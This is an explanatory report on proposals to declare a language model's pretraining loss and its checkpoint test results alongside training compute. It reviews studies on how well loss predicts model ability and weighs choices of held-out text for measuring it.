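# Reporting training loss and checkpoint results alongside training compute

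## What a compute figure leaves out

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train an AI model. At 40% of their top speed, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips take just under four months to perform 10^26 operations. In a training compute declaration, a developer reports this number to a regulator, a treaty partner or the public.

A compute figure lets regulators sort models before anyone knows what the models can do. Tests for dangerous abilities take time and require a trained model, whereas a developer can calculate the operation count before training starts, from the chips and the length of the run. Large runs also need large buildings full of chips, which inspectors may be able to find. Lawmakers have therefore used compute to decide which developers have compulsory safety duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold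 for a "frontier" model at 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). People who design international agreements rely on compute even more. One proposal, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances. The reasoning, according to the forum user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), is that publication is safe as long as monitors watch every cluster of chips large enough to use the advances.

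All of this treats compute as a stand-in for ability, and the stand-in has become a poor one.

### Why the same compute buys different models

How much a model learns from a given number of operations depends partly on its training data and design. If a developer removes duplicates and junk from the training text, the chips don't use operations on them. If the model uses only a fraction of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on any one piece of text, the developer can train a larger model with the same number of operations. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same level of capability, through better algorithms or better data. Most people, including Epoch AI, call this "algorithmic progress", though Epoch AI considers the name a bit of a misnomer.

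*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 such innovations in the training of just two models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and describes the resulting saving in compute as massive. The savings multiply together, so they can get very large. In September 2026 the startup Magic reported, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, that it had matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer operations. The run used around half of the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and some $0.5 million of chip time. Magic then scaled the recipe up tenfold, to under 2 × 10^24 operations, for about $4 million, and beat every openly available model of the same type at predicting text. A regulator who saw only the compute figures would rank this larger model far below the models it beat, and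 at less than a fiftieth of the American threshold.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. The count covers all of training, according to a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that backslashN reports. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run, even if it set no limit on the speed of its own research. If so, a duty that begins at 10^26 operations will miss many of the models its drafters had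 in mind. Since June 2026 Anthropic has been urging a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. That would catch more models now, but any fixed threshold will become outdated if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

A training run's effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the training method, and a compute declaration includes only the first factor. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and that methods introduced in 2026 achieve three times as much with each operation, so a model as good as Fable 5 would now take 10^26 operations. Both inputs are an outsider's guesses (Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26, and now thinks that several times too high), but he is right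 to account for both operations and efficiency.

A count of training operations is less exact than it looks, because chips can do arithmetic at different precisions. Nesov has to keep switching between 8-bit and 16-bit operations to reconcile the estimates. Nvidia's Rubin chips run 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, while on older chips the ratio was about two. A figure of 10^26 is therefore quite ambiguous without a number format. The count for any one model also excludes the compute a developer spends on experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with this gap, since a company with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods, and then train a strong model with less compute.

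### The stages of training

To understand the two proposed additions to the declaration, training loss and checkpoint results, readers need some idea of how developers train a language model.

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in a very large corpus from the tokens before it. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge, but it only continues text and has not been trained to answer requests.

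Post-training is everything the developer does after pretraining to make the model useful and improve its reasoning. It includes training on worked examples and, above all, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A program can check the answers to many of these tasks, such as mathematics and coding problems. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

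Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at least to avoid losing the whole run if hardware fails. The base model is one of these checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run and test it later, so if the developer keeps the files, they serve as a record of the model's development.

### Loss and perplexity

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. A model may have memorised passages it saw in training, so developers keep some text, called the held-out set, out of the training corpus and use it only for measurement.

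Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. Do the same for every token in the held-out set, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)]

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given the tokens before it. A probability of 1 adds nothing, since ln 1 = 0. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.105, 0.5 adds 0.693 and 0.1 adds 2.303. If the held-out text consisted of three tokens with those last three probabilities, the loss would be the average of the amounts they add, 1.03. A lower loss is better, and a token adds a lot to it when the model confidently predicted a different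 one.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Some writers use "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss. OpenAI puts the loss on code from its own codebase at about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for one of its late-2026 models, which correspond to perplexities of about 2.48 and 2.14. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token, e^−loss, was about 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the newer model.

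The drop in loss may look small for more than three years' work, partly because every text contains some tokens that nobody could predict, so the loss can never reach zero and the last improvements are the hard ones. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because it needs to store only what it failed to predict, and the loss determines how short the compressed file can be. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 cuts the storage for a thousand tokens from about 1,310 bits to about 1,100, or by a sixth.

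### What the two additions would tell a reader

The first proposed addition is the base model's loss on a held-out set. Loss reflects the combined effect of algorithms, data and compute, so reporting it alongside compute helps readers judge how much the algorithms and data contributed. If two developers declare the same compute and one reaches a clearly lower loss on the same text, that developer has better methods or better data. If a developer reaches last year's loss with a tenth of last year's compute, its methods have become about ten times more efficient, and a threshold set in operations is about ten times looser for that developer. Raschka wished for a version of OpenAI's published chart of loss against date with training compute on the horizontal axis, and declaring both figures would provide the data for such a plot.

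Loss measures only the base model, however, so it does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, estimates that a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture.

The second addition, results from checkpoints, helps with this. The developer saves copies of the model at agreed points in training, runs a small fixed set of tests on each (a checkpoint probe) and declares the scores. Imagine that developers A and B both declare 5 × 10^25 operations for their finished models, but A's checkpoint at 10^25 already scores as well as B's finished model. A reader now knows that A needed a fifth of the compute B did to reach that score, and can guess that A will be well ahead if both double their compute. Readers can also compare the base model's scores with those of checkpoints from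 post-training to see how much of the final ability came from reinforcement learning, which neither compute nor loss would show.

### Who is asking for loss figures

The request to share loss comes from inside the industry. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity as a metric that developers can compare with one another and use to inform shared safety standards, and released OpenAI's own measurements as a first step. He sees modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor, and so thinks progress in compression is what people should track. 机器之心 lists practical reasons too: a single number sums up broad ability, it does not max out the way benchmarks do, it may give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for, and a developer can measure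 it before reinforcement learning begins. Publishing the measurements also gave competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal, and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR said she hoped other companies would follow. Another METR employee, writing in a personal capacity on X, doubted that perplexity is exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days after OpenAI.

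### Declaring a figure and agreeing a limit

Pachocki's post makes two separate requests of developers. The first is to publish their loss. The second is to adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a certain milestone. Someone can support either request without the other. Kaplan calls Pachocki's publication a valuable contribution and responds with a similar publication, but considers loss a weak basis for a limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple limit under which nobody trains a model to a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They judge it good but less good than the alternatives.

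How far to trust a reported loss depends partly on whether a limit applies to it. A developer that only publishes its loss has, if anything, a reason to make it look good. Once a limit applies, a developer close to it has a reason to make the loss look worse, so the person checking the number has to look for overstated loss.

A developer may cross a compute threshold such as the one in SB 53, unlike a compute limit, but takes on duties by doing so. Compute declarations can also cover more than a single model. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how Anthropic divides its compute between uses. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish such a breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with their method and an estimated error rate. They would initially include it in the safety framework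 that SB 53 requires, then move it to a channel with real liability for misreporting, such as financial disclosures. The breakdown would cover the experiments that a single model's compute figure omits, but it would not show how good any model is.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures voluntarily. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set their thresholds in terms of training compute, and whether any rule now in force requires developers to report loss is unconfirmed.

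## Whether loss predicts ability better than compute

A regulator who already receives compute figures gains little from loss figures unless loss predicts a model's ability better than compute does. It may do so because compute, model size, training data and algorithms all raise ability largely by improving the model's predictions of text, which loss measures directly.

The number of operations in a pretraining run is roughly proportional to the model's parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens it reads. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that different ways of splitting the same budget lead to different losses.

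If compute, model size, data and algorithms affect ability only through loss, then the parameter count and the number of operations don't help predict ability once the loss is known. Researchers can test this by training models of several sizes, saving checkpoints along the way, and plotting each checkpoint's test score against its loss. If ability depends only on loss, the points from all the models lie on one curve. If plotting the same scores against compute gives a separate curve for each size, then compute leaves out information about ability that loss includes.

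However, models with equal loss have equal ability only if they improve on all kinds of text together, so they may not all fall on a single curve of ability against loss. The probability that a model gives the right answer to a question is e^−ℓ, where ℓ is its loss on that answer. A declared loss covers a large body of text, very little of which is exam answers. Suppose half of the held-out text is poetry and half is algebra. Model A has a loss of 2.4 on the poetry and 1.6 on the algebra, and model B has the reverse. Both average 2.0, but on a typical algebra token model A gives the correct continuation a probability of about 20% and model B only 9%.

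### Models trained on the same data

The early evidence came from families of models that shared their training data. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied checkpoints from six of Meta's open OPT models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six had the same tokenizer and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the checkpoints differed mainly in model size and how far training had progressed. The study measured each checkpoint's perplexity on held-out text, including books, news and subtitles, and its average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests. Each question followed two solved examples, and the model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length.

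They then plotted accuracy against perplexity, compute, tokens and training steps. The six models' curves largely overlapped when plotted against perplexity, so a small model and a large one with the same perplexity scored about the same. At the same compute, smaller models scored higher than larger ones, except for the 125-million-parameter model, because a larger model has trained on much less text after the same number of operations. At the same number of tokens or training steps, the larger models scored higher. Predicting a score from compute therefore also required knowing the model's size, which made little difference when predicting from perplexity.

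Xia and colleagues also looked at individual tokens, and their findings help explain why average loss predicts ability so well. Models of different sizes made similar predictions when their overall perplexity was similar. They learned to predict prepositions, determiners and punctuation early, and the larger models first learned what the smaller ones had learned, then went further. If every model learns the same things in the same order, one number is enough to measure its progress.

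Two models with the same perplexity can still predict some text differently. The researchers generated text to which a 125-million-parameter model assigned high probability and a 30-billion-parameter model assigned low probability. The sentences were grammatical but made little sense. All the models at first became better at predicting such text, but with more training the larger ones became worse at it, while the smallest did not.

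Du and colleagues, at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained models of 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters from scratch on up to 3 trillion tokens. They kept the data mix (four parts English to one part Chinese), tokenizer and architecture the same. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and scored it on 12 tests, six in English and six in Chinese. When scores were plotted against loss, the points from all three sizes fell on the same curve. They then trained 28 smaller models, each for a different planned length, and again found that models with equal loss had equal scores.

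The table gives the correlations for the six English tests. The Pearson coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and the Spearman coefficient measures how closely the ranking of checkpoints by loss matches their ranking by score. Because a lower loss goes with a higher score, a perfect correlation is −1.

| Test | What the model has to do | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
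| TriviaQA | Answer factual questions from memory | −0.994 | −0.996 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest next event | −0.994 | −0.996 |
| WinoGrande | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | −0.988 | −0.978 |
| RACE | Answer questions about an article | −0.963 | −0.977 |
| MMLU | Answer school, college and professional exam questions | −0.903 | −0.804 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics word problems | −0.874 | −0.975 |

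These correlations are very high, but the design makes them easier to achieve. With the data, tokenizer and architecture fixed, only the size of the model and the amount of text it reads can vary, and loss summarizes the two well. To be useful in a declaration, loss would also need to reflect differences in algorithms and data, which make two developers' compute figures hard to compare. Du and colleagues also checked Meta's LLaMA models, again a single family, by reading scores and losses off published charts. Most points again lay on one trend. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model early in training, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss, possibly because Meta had smoothed the curves.

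### Abilities that appear below a threshold

On four of the twelve tests (MMLU, GSM8K, the Chinese exam test C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. When the loss was above this threshold, accuracy on MMLU, which has four options per question, was around 25%. The threshold was the same for all three model sizes. The smaller models, which were trained on no more than 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four tests.

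The question format does not explain this, because scores on RACE rose from the start even though RACE and MMLU both consist of multiple-choice exam questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the reason is difficulty, since RACE supplies an article containing the answers and MMLU requires wide knowledge.

Other researchers had argued that sudden jumps of this kind come from the scoring. A multiple-choice question gives one mark or none, so a model can improve for a long time before its marks rise. Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two measures that change smoothly: the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The threshold remained under both measures. The Brier score improved a little while loss was still above the threshold, but it got no better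 than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" defines an emergent ability in terms of loss. A model's score above chance is zero while its loss L is above a threshold η. Below η, the score above chance is a function f(L) that rises as the loss falls. Since a larger model trained on the same text reaches a lower loss, this also explains the earlier observation that some abilities appear only in large models.

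Xia and colleagues saw a less abrupt version of the same pattern. Accuracy on six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden gains rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, which is a loss of about 2.1, but when they followed individual models through training, the growth looked smooth. Their 2.1 can't be directly compared with the 2.2 that Du and colleagues found, because the two teams used different tokenizers and different text, and Du and colleagues warn that losses measured on different corpora are not directly comparable. For the same reason, a rule could not use 2.2 as a danger threshold for other developers' models.

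A single test may also require several abilities with different thresholds. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small model on interrupted number sequences. When a sequence resumed, the model had to recall which one it was and then continue it. It learned to continue sequences well before it learned to recall the right one. Checkpoints of the open model OLMo showed a similar gap in translation, where the model could continue a translation before it could begin one. The researchers did not plot these results against loss. But if a task needs several skills, its threshold may be that of the skill the model learns last, and a test of the whole task would not detect the skills learned earlier.

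A fall in loss is a good reason to test a model again, but it does not show testers which new abilities to look for. If an ability appears only below a certain loss, scores at higher losses give no sign of it. This weakens the hope that loss could give early warning of abilities nobody has yet tested for.

### Models from different developers

A regulator will mostly compare models from different companies, with different data, tokenizers and designs. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the first broad comparison of this kind, covering 31 public base models. It tested 19 general-purpose models from nine families, including Llama, Falcon, Mistral and Qwen, on all 12 benchmarks. It tested the other models, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics, only on the benchmarks in their own area.

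The choice of text was an important part of the design. The researchers could not see what the developers had trained on, so they collected the newest text they could find, which the models were unlikely to have read. They also matched the text to the ability:

- for knowledge and common sense, 131 million characters of web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, dated September and October 2023;
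- for coding, 98 million characters from GitHub, mainly in Python, because the coding benchmarks use Python;
- for mathematics, 101 million characters of papers from arXiv's mathematics section.

They measured loss in bits per character because the models' tokenizers split text differently. They also limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context improves prediction but would not have helped on the benchmarks, whose questions were all too short to need it.

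Average benchmark score and average bits per character had a correlation of −0.93. A typical model's score was about 3 points from the fitted straight line, and changing the wording of a prompt can easily move a score by that much. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was around −0.95. Mixtral and Jamba also fitted the line, although their architectures differ a lot from those of the other models.

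When the team deliberately paired benchmarks with mismatched text, such as web pages with mathematics or code with general knowledge, the correlation became much weaker. Even a milder mismatch had an effect. For MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, the correlation strengthened from −0.89 with web text to −0.93 with textbooks. The result therefore holds for loss on text related to the ability being tested, and a single loss figure on a company's own code may be a poor guide to ability in biology, for example.

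The three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their loss predicted, and a statistical check suggested that Alibaba had included benchmark questions in the training data. The researchers left these models out of the mathematics fit. DeepSeek's coding models also scored higher than predicted on two benchmarks, and the researchers guessed at a similar cause but could not verify it. Excluding outliers makes the correlation look stronger, so −0.95 slightly overstates it for mathematics. The outliers also suggest that loss, unlike compute, can help detect leaked questions. Training on benchmark questions raises a model's score without making it much better at predicting fresh text, so a score far above what the loss predicts is a reason to check for leaks.

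This study did not compare loss with compute. Its correlation of −0.93 shows that loss still predicts ability well when developers, data and designs all differ. To show that loss predicts ability better than compute does, the researchers would have needed the training compute of the same models and a second fit of ability against compute.

The relation looks less consistent in newer models. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding part of the earlier study with more recent models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and Meta's Llama 3.1, and found no clear correlation with the earlier method. They attributed this to the tests as much as to the models. Some base models gave answers in a format the grading program could not read, and some developers had included instruction examples in pretraining, which inflated the scores.

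They made three changes. They replaced three Python benchmarks with a set that covered several programming languages and also tested explaining, reasoning about and repairing code. They briefly trained every model on the same 4,995 examples to teach it only the answer format, and stopped once about 99% of its answers were readable. On one benchmark, this cut the small model StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to 1. They also collected 17 million characters of code from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024.

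After these changes the correlation was −0.956, but it was between loss and the logarithm of the score. In this relation, each equal cut in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor, so the same improvement in loss adds more points for a strong model than for a weak one. The logarithmic fit had an error of 0.057, compared with 0.115 for the straight line. If the team measured the first error on logged scores and the second on raw ones, the errors are in different units and can't be compared directly. The curve also can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

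Xuyang and colleagues consider the fit too loose to calculate a model's coding ability, or its score on any one benchmark, from its loss. Scores on repair tasks were widely scattered, and SQL fitted worse than Python. One multi-language benchmark did not fit at all on its own, because several Qwen models filled their answers with repetitions and stray characters. Their work confirms the direction of the 2024 result but casts doubt on whether the relationship is linear. It also shows that comparing base models fairly takes a lot of preparation.

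### Where the relation breaks down

Averages over many tests can hide tests on which loss predicts badly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed results from a 2024 project that had trained models of various sizes on several public collections of web text and scored them on 46 tasks. On 18 of the tasks (39%), the scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, for example score = a × e^(c × loss) + b.

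The other 28 failed in different ways. On some tasks, scores fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. On others, scores were too noisy to follow, had no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped, as in the threshold results above. Falling scores are worse than a jump for someone reading a declaration, because the loss then ranks models in the wrong order. A jump only makes scores harder to forecast, since a model with a lower loss is still at least as good as one with a higher loss.

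Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of held-out text could reverse a comparison between models. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the web collection RedPajama reached good scores at a higher loss than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code, the order reversed. The training data therefore affects how much ability a model has at a given loss.

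They also compared the 2024 project with a second one that had used some of the same training data and ten of the same tasks. The second project included 200 checkpoints from models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and the researchers measured the loss of all of them on C4. The trends in the two projects still differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. The projects also used different prompts, numbers of worked examples and answer formats. For one task, the first project's software contained wrong answer keys, and the researchers excluded that task from their analysis.

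BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in the second project because the models' losses were too close together. The trend appeared over the wider range of losses in the first project. A regulator comparing three leading models whose losses differ by a few hundredths could easily have the same problem, with noise in the tests larger than any difference in scores that loss could predict.

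The 39% figure is the share of tasks in one project that fit one simple family of curves, so it does not mean that loss fails to predict ability 61% of the time. The researchers also did not test whether compute would have done better. They note that earlier attempts to predict scores directly from parameters, data or compute were often noisy. Many teams have found loss more stable. Some researchers use neither loss nor compute, and infer a general ability score from published benchmark results. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may make the relation between loss and ability more reliable, and recommend checking it for each task and setting before relying on it.

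The clearest failure so far comes from chemistry. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models with 60,000 to 204 million parameters to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings. They tested the models on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV or what its quantum properties are. They changed model size, data and compute one at a time and kept the other two fixed.

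The loss fell with each increase in model size, data or compute. Scores generally improved with larger models. Increasing the data from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens also helped, but going on to 5.3 billion brought little gain or made scores worse. With more compute, scores peaked before the model finished its first pass through the data, while the loss kept falling for three more passes. After the peak, scores stopped improving when the researchers retrained the model for each task, and got worse when they froze it and trained only a simple final layer. With the frozen model, a lower loss during training went with a worse score on 26 of the 36 tasks.

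The models' loss fell on the test molecules too, so they were getting better at predicting those strings but no better at the chemistry questions. This suggests that differences between the training and test molecules don't explain the lack of improvement. Two alternative measures, one based on the curvature of the loss and one on the direction of training updates, did not reliably predict the scores either. Sagawa and Kojima conclude that developers may need to test checkpoints regularly on a small sample of the task they care about.

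How far this carries over to chatbots is uncertain. The chemical models learned to fill gaps rather than predict the next token, read the same data four times, and needed extra training before they could answer anything. Large language models read far more varied text and can answer questions directly. Still, a model can get better at predicting a field's notation without learning more about the field, so a lower loss may not mean better specialised abilities.

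### From these experiments to a frontier model

Frontier models are much larger than any in these experiments. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 32-billion-parameter model of Du and colleagues took about 5 × 10^23 operations, a two-hundredth of the American threshold of 10^26. The largest OPT model took about 3 × 10^23. The chemical model in the compute experiment needed about 1.5 × 10^18 for one pass through its data, nearly 70 million times less than the threshold.

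The size gap matters less than the gap in loss. A curve fitted to one range of losses may not hold at lower losses, which frontier models are reaching quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI base models, all measured on the same held-out code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The older studies could neither find nor rule out thresholds for new abilities at these lower losses, and Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that further thresholds exist.

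The tests were also easy by current standards. Almost all have short questions with one correct answer, and many are multiple choice, a format Xia and colleagues chose because it is closest to what pretraining teaches. The abilities that worry regulators, such as breaking into a computer system or working for hours without supervision, require a long series of correct steps. If each of 100 steps has to succeed, raising the success rate per step from 97% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from about 5% to about 37%. A small gain in prediction could therefore produce a large gain on a long task, but nobody in these studies measured such a gain.

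Pretraining loss does not capture ability gained in post-training. When legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of a model's total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, so it made sense to judge a model by that stage. In 2024, Huang and colleagues wrote that a model's ability was commonly thought to form in pretraining and stay relatively fixed afterwards. Reinforcement learning has since made that view untenable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, according to figures from Kaplan's post reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Kaplan claims only that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and the experiments support that.

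For base models, the evidence favours loss over compute, most strongly when the models come from one developer with one recipe. Across developers, loss on suitable fresh text ranks base models quite well on average, and compute ranks them badly when training methods differ as much as Magic's and DeepSeek's did. None of these six experiments took base models from several developers, with known training compute, and measured whether loss or compute better predicts their scores on hard tasks. Outsiders could do this for open models whose developers publish their compute. For frontier models, only the developers have the checkpoints, and they would first have to give the base models some common training in the answer format, as Xuyang and colleagues did. Otherwise the comparison would partly measure which models can follow instructions.

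## Choosing the text on which loss is measured

The same model might have a loss of 0.8 on tidy program code and 2.5 on forum posts, so a reader can't interpret a declared loss without knowing what text it was measured on. Someone drafting a declaration form has to decide who supplies the text, what kinds of writing it includes, and how much of it there should be. A harder problem is that developers train on different mixtures of text, so even a carefully chosen shared test favours the developer whose mixture resembles it most.

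### Who supplies the text

OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase. The main advantage is that outsiders have never had the code, so it is unlikely to appear in the web pages and public repositories that make up a training corpus. The notes *GPT 4.5* record OpenAI staff calling the internal codebase their best held-out set and joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

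The held-out text should be secret because, if it is too close to the training text, a change that only helps the model memorise will look like a change that makes it smarter. Researchers call the presence of test text in the training data leakage, and even a little can have a large effect. Suppose a model's loss on unseen code is 1.00, but 2% of the held-out tokens come from files it has memorised and predicts almost perfectly. Its measured loss is then about 0.98. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, so this leak would look like nearly a year of progress.

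Outsiders can't repeat a measurement made on a private set, and the developer could pick code that its newest model happens to handle well. Private sets especially hinder comparison between companies. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, and Kaplan's article shows the two companies' losses on separate charts. Neither company has the other's codebase, so nobody can put both on one scale, and OpenAI acknowledges that losses are hard to compare across laboratories. Readers can still compare trends. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks that is fine at first, because the change in loss from one model to the next within the same family matters most.

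Comparing trends between companies also needs care. If most of OpenAI's held-out code were boilerplate that any good model predicts, its models would have less room to improve, and an improvement that cut Anthropic's loss by 0.10 might cut OpenAI's by 0.05. A change of pace within one company, such as the sevenfold speed-up that Cotra and Denain found at OpenAI, is easier to trust, because OpenAI tested all its models on the same code.

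**A public shared set** makes losses comparable across developers, because they all run their models on the same text. Anyone can also repeat the measurement on an open model. Researchers have used shared sets for decades, including the Penn Treebank's Wall Street Journal articles from 1989. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger public set, with 124 million tokens from 16 sources.

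Anything public can leak into training data, however. To prevent this, Magnusson and colleagues searched their own models' training data for paragraphs that also appeared in the test set, and removed every training document that contained one. They ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 words and symbols, which often match by coincidence. They did not clean the code, because it consists almost entirely of short lines that many files repeat, so they left it out of their main comparison. A public set of code, the kind of text OpenAI and Anthropic use, would therefore need some other safeguard. Exact matching also misses reworded or translated passages. Only the developer has the training data, so a regulator would have to trust its claim to have cleaned the data.

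**A secret shared set**, held by a government institute or an independent evaluator, still allows models to be compared and removes most of the leakage. But to run the test, either the developer must hand over its base model, one of its most valuable secrets, or the third party must send the text to the developer, who can then keep a copy. Running the test in a secure facility avoids both problems but takes more work. An easier method is to prepare several sealed batches of text and use each one once. The evaluator would measure at least one older model on both the old and the new batch to compare their difficulty.

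Whoever supplies the text can also choose writing from after every model's training cutoff, the date of the newest text in its corpus. Huang and colleagues aimed for this, and so did Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, for models whose files anyone can download. The appeal is that a regulator needs to know only a date, not the contents of the corpus. The drawbacks are practical:

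- The text goes stale. The next model's corpus may include it, so the evaluator has to collect new text and run the older models again.
- Recent text is not entirely new, since people quote old articles and copy old code.
- Fresh text is hard on old models. Text from 2026 mentions events, products and software that a model with a 2023 cutoff has never met, so a curve drawn on it will overstate progress somewhat.
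- Recent text is usually in copyright. Ivanov published the code for the study but not the text, and warns that running the collection scripts again may not produce identical data.

### Code, web text or a mixture

*Paloma* was an early demonstration of how much a single average loss can hide. Magnusson and colleagues used existing labels to divide their 16 sources into 546 domains, such as a single programming language, academic field, website or subreddit. They then trained six one-billion-parameter models with the same recipe, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different public corpus. Three of the corpora contained only Common Crawl web pages, while the other three also included sources such as books, academic papers and code.

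Larger models and longer training improved the loss in nearly all domains. But in some domains, models trained only on Common Crawl did not improve consistently as they trained on more text. A regulator who saw only the average loss would see steady progress and miss these exceptions.

In the most extreme case, one model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that partly overlapped with it, which correspond to losses of 2.6 and 12.9. The second loss is worse than the 10.8 the model would have had if it gave every token in its vocabulary of about 50,000 the same probability. Magnusson and colleagues use this example to show that how a collector prepares text can matter as much as what its writers wrote. If such badly matched text made up 1% of a held-out set, it would raise the average loss by about 0.10, or two-thirds of OpenAI's improvement from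 GPT-4 to its late-2026 model.

Researchers have found that the most common strings account for most of the loss. A falling average loss may therefore mainly reflect better prediction of ordinary words, and it may barely change when a model gets better at predicting the rare technical terms a regulator might care about.

The weights in a mixture can decide which model looks better. The two models that tied on an even mixture of poetry and algebra each had a loss of 1.6 on their better subject and 2.4 on the other. If the set is 30% poetry and 70% algebra, the model that is better at algebra has a loss of 1.84 and the other has 2.16. Which weighting is right depends on what the reader wants to know.

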